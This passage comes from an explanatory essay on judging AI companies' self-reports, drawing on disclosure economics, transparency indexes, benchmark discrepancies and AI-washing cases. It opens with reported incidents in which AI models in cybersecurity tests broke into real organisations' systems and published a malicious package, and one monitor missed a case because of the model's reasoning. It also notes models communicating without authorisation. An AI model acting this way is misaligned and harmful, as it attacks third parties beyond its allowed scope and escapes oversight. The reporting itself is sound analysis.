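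On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the case with the most serious impact, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

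An admission can be very strong evidence even from a company that usually hides its failures. Before reading this one, a reader might have thought such break-ins only 5% likely, or odds of 1 to 19. Perhaps a company would publish an admission like this 30% of the time if the break-ins had happened, since many would keep quiet, and only 0.1% of the time if they hadn't. The admission would then multiply the reader's odds by 300, raising the probability to about 94%.

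A company's statement deserves extra weight only where it hurts the company. Anthropic also wrote that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model's dispositions. That explanation is the more favourable one for a company that sells models, and a reader should have given it about as much credit as any other favourable sentence in a blog post.

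Anthropic withdrew the explanation six weeks later. It had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded in September that the models had been biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the malicious-package case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

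An admission of three incidents is also poor evidence that there were only three. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and never claimed that the list was complete. In a letter dated 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the company still hadn't explained which dates, models and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could now rule out other cases. A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which was recorded in transcripts that its first search had missed.

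In its July post, Anthropic also assured readers that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. In September, Anthropic reported tests in which one set of its safeguards would have blocked all three of the original incidents and another would have blocked two. These results are more specific than the July claim, but they still come from the company testing its own product.

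One admission of failure doesn't show that a company is candid in general. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and it had to notify the victims, any of whom could have gone public. So keeping quiet may have looked riskier than it would have a month earlier.

### Could an alarming disclosure be advertising?

Admitting to an incident might help an AI company rather than hurt it, because a model that can break into companies is evidently powerful. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased the July announcement as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

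The argument also has a political version. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a cynical reading in which industry leaders stress or exaggerate the danger to look like the only people who can deal with it. Regulators then rely on them for guidance, and the industry gains more control over its own oversight. In its September report, Anthropic did combine its admissions with some lobbying, by pleading for coordinated "pacing" of frontier AI development.

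These motives give less reason to doubt that the break-ins happened. If Anthropic had invented them, three outside organisations, the contractor that built the tests and a public software registry could all have contradicted the story. The advertising theory is a bigger problem for claims that have no evidence outside the company, such as that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable.

Some details help separate the two readings. A company advertising its model's power would probably emphasise how sophisticated the attacks were, but Anthropic wrote that the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. It did emphasise that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real, which is good publicity for a company that promotes itself on safety. But in September it reported that this may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns.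 A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish that.

A company's stated principles are more credible if it accepts real losses to keep them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies can easily include such warnings in a prospectus, so Anthropic's dispute with the US government is better evidence. According to Nolan, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. That suggests Anthropic is willing to lose business over some of its stated principles, although it doesn't show that every alarming disclosure is sincere.

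Another useful test is whether a company lets outsiders examine its evidence, since a company that exaggerates a danger has good reason to keep them away from it. Anthropic's record is mixed. It published the transcript of the malicious-package incident and agreed to let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigate, but it didn't give Casar the logs he asked for.

Other evidence fits a sincere company and a cynical one equally well, so it shouldn't change anyone's view of which kind the company is. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants most of the proposed restraints to apply to the whole industry. A sincere company might take that position because it thinks slowing down alone would achieve nothing, and a cynical one might take it because it wants rules that hold back its rivals.

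On balance, the disclosures of 2026 look more like real admissions, presented somewhat favourably, than like advertising. The most mundane failures are the hardest to explain as publicity. In August, for example, Anthropic revealed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for a large group of contractors, which does little to make the models look powerful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company had volunteered alarming information it didn't have to disclose, and that his opinion of it had improved moderately, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

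### Honest mistakes

The case of the missing filters also shows how a company can publish a false statement without lying. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

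In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", and that the report hadn't considered the contractor platforms at all. When the company reviewed the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report seems to have been written without knowledge of the gap, so whether Anthropic was lying was the wrong question to ask at the time.

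A company is made up of many people, and one team may know something that the people writing a report don't. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's own account of its 2026 incident, which says an internal team saw models communicating without authorisation in late May but nobody escalated it. If OpenAI's management had said in June that the company knew of no such behaviour, the statement could have been sincere but wrong.

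An honest company can still be wrong about its own practices, which limits how much its honesty should raise a reader's belief. Take the claim "our filters run on all traffic", again starting from even odds, and suppose a company would make it 90% of the time if it were true. If the claim is false, suppose the company is unaware of the problem half the time and is then just as likely to make the claim. When it does know, it makes the claim only 2% of the time because it fears a lawsuit. Overall, it would make the claim 46% of the time when the claim is false, so the statement should raise a reader's belief to about 66%. If the company never lied, belief would rise only to about 67%.

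Better knowledge helps much more. If the company were unaware of the problem in only one case in ten, belief would rise to 89%. The earlier example, in which liability cut the second figure to 10%, implicitly assumed that the company knew its own practices about this well.

The law only sometimes encourages companies to check whether their statements are true. California's ban on false statements has a good-faith exception, so an honest mistake will often go unpunished, and a company may have little reason to look for bad news. Under section 11, a company can be liable even for an honest mistake in its share-offering documents, which gives it a reason to check first.

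Readers can ask how the company would have found out if its statement were false. In the tests that led to the break-ins, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. It believed this and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but nobody had properly checked the connections. After finding the fourth incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and reported finding no other incidents as serious as those four. This finding deserves more belief than a bare assurance because the search also found the four known incidents again. It could still have missed a case that looked harmless to Claude. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the malicious-package incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

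## What can be inferred from what a company leaves out

AI companies publish nothing about most of their internal practices. Economists showed in the 1980s that readers should assume the worst about what a company leaves out only under strict conditions.

### When silence should mean the worst

Suppose five AI companies run programs that monitor internal use of their models, and these programs read 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of sessions. Readers know the five figures but not which company has which. Any company can publish its own figure for free, anyone can check it, and every company wants readers to think its figure is high.

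If all five stay silent, readers can only assume that each company is at the average, 50%. The companies at 70% and 90% would look better if they published their figures, so they do. The average of the three silent companies is now 30%, which gives the company at 50% a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 20%, so the company at 30% publishes too. Only the company at 10% is still silent, and readers can work out its figure exactly.

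Economists call this "unraveling". *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it can happen even with a single seller. In the paper's example, buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller can't lie about the number. If the seller says there are "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. By the same logic, a reader should take "our monitor reads at least 60% of sessions" to mean exactly 60%.

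*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to hide nothing. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman withholds something.

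Grossman asked whether governments need to require disclosure or only ban lying. If unraveling worked perfectly, a ban on lying would be enough. But unraveling works badly for AI companies' internal practices, partly because outsiders usually can't check the figures. A company with excellent monitoring can't easily prove it, so it gains less by disclosing it. And if readers don't know an unreleased model exists, they can't notice that the company has withheld its tests of that model.

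### Why better companies may stay silent too

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that unraveling stops partway when disclosure harms the company. Suppose companies' monitoring figures are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and publishing harms a company as much as a 20-point drop in readers' estimate of its monitoring. Every company below 40% will stay silent, and readers will correctly guess that the silent companies average 20%. A company at exactly 40% does equally well either way, because publishing gives it 40 minus 20, and silence also gives it 20. Silence therefore shows that a company is below 40%, but not that it is the worst. If the harm reaches 50 points, no company publishes, and readers learn nothing from silence.

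For AI companies, the main risks of disclosure are lost trade secrets, weaker security and lawsuits. An omission is stronger evidence of bad practices when these risks are greater for companies with worse practices. A company that paid for all its training data risks little by listing the sources, while one that used pirated books could be sued for an enormous sum. Silence about training data is therefore some evidence of legally risky data, but it is fairly weak evidence because a cautious lawyer would probably tell either company to say nothing.

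A silent company may also have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied what happens when the audience can't tell whether a firm has the information. Companies with bad figures can then hide among companies that never measured. Suppose a share *p* of companies have measured their monitoring, again with figures spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Readers' best guess *x* about a silent company is the average over the companies that never measured, which average 50%, and those that measured and got less than *x*:

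x = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (x/100) × (x/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (x/100)]

If half of companies have measured, *x* is about 41%, so silence is only a mildly bad sign. If 90% have measured, *x* falls to 24%. This gives a company a reason not to measure, or to hide that it has. A company may also omit a problem simply because it doesn't know about it, as apparently happened when Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the missing contractor filters.

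Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a laboratory game in which a sender could truthfully disclose private information or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

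Companies can benefit from staying silent even if only a minority of readers trust them. The earlier case assumed that publishing is free and every company has measured. If half of readers also assume that a silent company is average, at 50%, companies below about 33% will stay silent. Their true average is about 17%, so the trusting readers overestimate them threefold. The sceptical readers estimate this average correctly, but the companies still gain by staying silent.

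### Putting a number on silence

These theories explain why silence is usually some evidence against a company but rarely proof. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is. Suppose 50 out of 100 companies have a good practice, such as human review of every change to the code that trains their models. Of those 50, 80% disclose it, and 10% of the other 50 falsely claim it.

| | Say they have the practice | Say nothing | Total |
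|---|---|---|---|
| Have it | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Don't have it | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Ten of the 55 silent companies have the practice, so learning that a company is silent lowers the reader's estimate that it has the practice from 50% to about 18%. That is a large drop, but it still leaves almost one chance in five that the company has the practice.

The result depends heavily on how many good companies disclose the practice. If only 20% did, 40 good companies would be silent alongside 45 bad ones. A silent company would then have a 47% chance of being good, and we could infer almost nothing from its silence.

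Readers can also overlook disclosures. If a reader missed a quarter of them in the original example, about 11 companies that had disclosed the practice would appear silent, and the chance that an apparently silent company has the practice would rise to 30%. Before treating silence as evidence, a reader should search thoroughly and ideally ask the company.

### What the 2025 Transparency Index found

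Nobody knows what share of AI companies with a good practice disclose it. A rough substitute is how many comparable companies publish the same information. The best source for this is a yearly scorecard of companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

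The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports on their own practices. Seven agreed, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public information. Two researchers independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

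The companies differed enormously. IBM got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the Index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Mistral got 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. (The paper also gives Anthropic's score as 43 and Meta's as 28, but only the higher figures fit its overall average of 40.69.)

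A company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, as IBM has. It got every point on data, computing and other resources, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that only IBM described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate them. IBM probably had less to lose from disclosure, though. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and the companies thought to use the most computing power tend to disclose the least about how much they use.

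The companies' lowest average scores for disclosure were 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for how customers use the models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' effects on society. They averaged 69% for their acceptable-use policies, which customers need to see anyway.

The counts for single indicators are more useful to someone trying to interpret one company's silence.

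| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who provides the computing power | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
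| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

A company that published no capability tests would be an outlier, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether its results were poor. Midjourney was the only company that published none, but it makes images and may not see the usual tests as relevant. A company that says nothing about the overlap between its training data and its test questions is doing the same as everyone else, so its silence is a good reason to trust all the companies' test scores a little less, not just its own.

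The middle of the table is harder to interpret. Only four companies published risk tests at release, either because few ran good tests or because few that ran them wanted to publish. The four included Anthropic and OpenAI, so silence from another company with similarly powerful models should be treated as stronger evidence than the low total suggests. A company that published late would also get a zero. This may have happened to Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 model card significantly late, according to Stanford HAI.

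The gap between 12 companies and four fits the theory that companies disclose what makes them look good. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's liability.

### Missing information that existed all along

Some of what companies in the Index appeared to leave out was information that searchers had failed to find. For the six companies that didn't write reports, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and on an average of eight, the researchers found information that the agent had missed. If specialists miss that much, a reader who spends an afternoon on a company's website will miss more. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert still had to check its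 results.

Other information became public only because somebody asked. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those that didn't. Part of the gap is probably because more open companies are more willing to take part. But on 59% of the indicators about resources, only companies that had written a report scored a point, often with facts that hadn't been public.

The security of model weights, for example, was the weakest area in the study of the White House commitments, which used evidence up to the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies described their measures, some of them for the first time. The two studies covered different companies and required different details, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. But they suggest that some companies that scored zero in the earlier study had security measures they hadn't described.

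A company's silence is stronger evidence after someone has asked it for the information, because it can't have overlooked the question. Its reasons for not answering can also be informative. Anthropic's explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators was that the information was proprietary, which adds little because a company could say this about almost anything. Google was more specific about computing power, arguing that competitors could combine exact figures with other facts about the model to work out its methods. An outsider can at least assess that argument, and ask why it would also justify withholding, for example, the energy used in training.

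### Did transparency really decline?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but much of the drop comes from changes in the Index itself. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half.

Nine companies appear in both years. Going by their individual changes, their average score fell by only five or six points, about a third of the headline drop. Seven of the nine scored lower, with Mistral down 37 points and Meta down 29, but IBM rose by 31 and Writer by 16. Even these changes reflect differences in the questions as well as in company behaviour. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

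The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had approached more companies, but the number that agreed halved, from 14 to seven.

The best evidence of a decline in transparency is that a company stopped publishing information it used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs reported training an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for its newer one. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used, then only the type. These omissions are easier to interpret than those of a company that never disclosed the information. The company evidently knew how to collect the information and once thought it safe to publish, so the costs, the company's priorities or the information itself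 has probably changed.

The December 2025 edition of the Index appears to be the latest, so its scores predate California's SB 53. It also has hardly any indicators on how companies use models internally, so a company could score well while disclosing almost nothing about that use.

### Good news in securities filings

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones, so the overall picture can be wrong even when every sentence is accurate. Company filings with the SEC are a natural place to look for it, because they must be truthful but leave companies some choice about what to include.

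Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies made on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. Companies use this form to announce significant events, generally within four business days. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the 7,440 filings with enough text as positive (66.6%), negative (18.4%) or neutral (15.1%). Most of the filings concerned commercial matters, and few mentioned AI safety.

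Selective disclosure would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't proof of it. The period was a boom, so perhaps two-thirds of the significant AI events at these companies really were good news. Nobody has a complete list of the events to compare with the filings. The language model may also have misclassified some announcements as good news because companies tend to write them in a cheerful tone.

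The study also mostly covers companies that use AI rather than those that build the most powerful models. Amazon filed 14 of the forms, Meta 12 and Nvidia 11. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time and didn't have to file any.

The rules for the form affect what can be inferred from a company's silence. Since 2023, companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident under its own heading. AI failures have no such heading, and companies put most of their AI news under a voluntary one for "other events". A company that has filed nothing about a cyberattack either had no material attack, hasn't recognised one, or is breaking a specific rule. If it has filed nothing about a failure of its AI system, it may have decided that the failure wasn't important enough to report. Strauss and colleagues propose a separate heading for AI incidents, which would make silence about them more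 informative.

### What omission did to the record on antidepressants

In medicine, researchers have had a rare chance to compare the published record with nearly everything that companies left out. Drug companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use the results to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) checked which of 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants had appeared in medical journals.

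| FDA's view of the result | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. The drugs still did better than a placebo overall, so the omissions exaggerated a real effect.

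Silence in this case was almost as strong a sign of bad results as Grossman and Milgrom predicted, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had failed to show a clear benefit. But unraveling didn't happen, because Milgrom's condition that the audience can detect withholding wasn't met. Most doctors didn't know that the missing trials existed, so they had no reason to be suspicious.

AI companies' safety tests have no equivalent of the FDA's register. If a company ran ten tests of its monitoring system and published the best three, an outsider would see three good results and no sign of the other seven. SB 53 helps a little by making companies describe what they redact from the documents it requires, so readers know something is missing, but it doesn't make them list every test they ran. The antidepressant figures show how misleading a record can be even when many of the reports in it are accurate,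 but they can't be used to estimate how much AI companies omit.

Leaving results unpublished is only one way to control what outsiders know. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four kinds of harmful practice. Their examples of how each might look at an AI company are hypothetical.

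| Practice | What the company influences | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | What research takes place, and how | It never tests whether its monitor can catch sabotage |
| Information visibility | Who sees the results, inside and outside | It runs the test but shows the result only to executives |
| Perceived credibility | How far people trust the evidence | It dismisses a sound outside study as unrealistic |
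| Information acknowledgment | Whether it recognises the risk at all | It calls repeated failures isolated bugs |

Ezell and Bucknall argue only that AI companies may have incentives to do these things, not that they do them. Their categories are still useful because each calls for different evidence. Leaked documents or a lawsuit could reveal a hidden test result, but if nobody ran the test, there is no result to reveal, and the company could truthfully say that it knew of no problem. A register of tests therefore wouldn't be enough. Ezell and Bucknall discuss other remedies, including moving risk assessment outside the company and requiring companies to carry out particular experiments.

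## How accurate company reports have proved when checked

A company that leaves nothing out can still publish wrong figures. Checking them requires a separate record, such as air monitor readings, independent test results or court exhibits.

### Toxic emissions and air monitors

American factories must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and the agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The EPA also runs air monitors. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reported figures with the monitor readings in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* and found that when plants reported large drops in air emissions, the monitors didn't always show similar drops in concentration.

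That mismatch could have innocent causes. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses that don't report to the inventory, and plants may estimate their releases with a formula instead of measuring them. So de Marchi and Hamilton also checked whether the reported figures followed Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit *d* turns up with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Invented or heavily rounded figures often break this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, broke it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates of those two chemicals, though the test can't show whether the inaccuracy was deliberate or careless.

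A later study suggests that at least some of the error came from laziness or ignorance. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that reports became significantly more accurate after the EPA tightened its rules on lead in 2001. This surprised them, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty had apparently fallen. They suggest that the tighter rules made plants invest in ways that improved their reporting, and that growing public awareness of lead's dangers also helped.

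*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) reached a more favourable result. It examined total releases from 7,684 facilities in areas with a history of flooding and found that the digits fit Benford's law, which it took as a sign that errors and manipulation weren't widespread. But this is a weaker test because it used no monitors and pooled all the chemicals, which could hide a problem with one of them. If every plant reported half of its emissions, the digits would still fit, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor doesn't change Benford's pattern.

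### OpenAI's o3 and the 25% score

The best-known gap in AI between a company's reported score and an outside test involves FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% when it demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

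BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* lists several differences that could explain the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own reasoning puzzles, said that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the public version did significantly worse than the earlier version when ARC Prize tested it.

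The 25% score was therefore probably a real result, but for a model that customers could not buy. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's later result. But a customer who went by the headline number would have expected the product to solve about two and a half times as many problems as it did.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and admits to not having explained the relationship clearly enough. The funding is a reason to worry about the test in general, but it can't easily explain a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

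### Benchmark scores that held up

Epoch AI also did a more systematic comparison, which got much less attention. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight companies and compared the published score with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
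| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral's score came from an outside tester that the company endorsed, so it isn't really a self-report. Six of the other seven scores are higher than Epoch's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher, which could easily be chance. But the margins of error are so wide that the test could have detected only a gap of about four to six points in any one model, and small exaggerations could have been missed.

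An earlier gap on the same questions was bigger. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts.

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a fellowship project, found that companies' own figures averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones across 194 pairs of scores, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. However, the project's methods page, *How We Built This*, gives an example with a gap of 0.2 points and describes it as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. The same page says that an audit found 27 problems with the project's methods. It is plausible that companies report higher scores than independent testers do,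 but a better study is needed to establish how much higher.

### Accurate scores that still mislead

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark, make no mistakes and still get different scores. Much of the difference comes from the harness, or scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages what it remembers. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the group significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so even Epoch's own scores from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable.

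OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, which owns the test, confirmed that score using a more powerful harness than its standard one. It also published a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

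OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using its own set-up. It reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the test's public tasks when OpenAI turned on two settings it already uses in its products. If customers get those settings, a test without them understates the performance they see. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal tools. Readers can't tell from a headline like "99.9%" whether the score reflects what customers get or how the model compares with others given the same tools.

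A company can also choose which test results to publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about level with American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI chose, CAISI (2026) put it level with one released eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, but the model fell behind on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. On a private software test called PortBench, for example, it scored 44%, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

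Some caution is reasonable because CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't rerun a private test. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

CAISI found one claim by another Chinese company, Z.ai, accurate and another doubtful. Z.ai called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. For its mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and the scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

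Even an accurate score can become less meaningful later. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and companies, including OpenAI, routinely quoted scores on it to promote new models. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had probably seen some of the material in training, and recommended a different test.

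### Numbers that changed after publication

Outsiders also got a rare view of a company revising its figures, because the Internet Archive had saved several versions of OpenAI's launch post for Astra. Forlini (2026) compared these versions in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. The mathematics score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Some changes went against OpenAI's interest. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark, and OpenAI's own older model briefly looked better at hacking, which made Astra's improvement look smaller.

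OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are common. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious, because a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and publish the best result. They also complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The changes went in both directions, which looks more like a rushed launch than a plan to deceive, but a score that halves and then doubles within about a day should be treated as a rough estimate.

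The case of Meta's Llama 4 is worse. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Yet Epoch's table includes a Llama 4 model whose GPQA score held up. One accurate score, even on a well-known test, is therefore poor evidence that the company's other scores are accurate.

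### Claims to investors

The clearest falsehoods come from much smaller companies. The SEC calls false or exaggerated claims about using AI "AI washing". In March 2024, it announced its first two settlements with investment advisers over such claims. These are the findings or allegations in four cases.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had never built that system | $225,000 penalty |
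| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Settlement with no fine |
| Nate (2025) | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases | The true automation rate was effectively zero, and workers overseas did the job by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |

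A different harness or model version can't explain these gaps, and ignorance can't explain all of them. According to the SEC's order, Delphia told the agency's examiners in 2021 that it hadn't used client data in this way, but kept making the claim afterwards. Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the charges over Nate were allegations when prosecutors announced them.

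None of the four companies trains frontier models, so the cases are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. We also can't count the accurate claims, because the SEC doesn't publish the statements about AI that it checked and found to be true.

### Training data

Copyright lawsuits have forced companies to reveal more about their training data than they disclosed in any summary. Meta's first Llama paper, published in February 2023, was fairly open and named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Writers sued Meta that summer and cited the paper as evidence.

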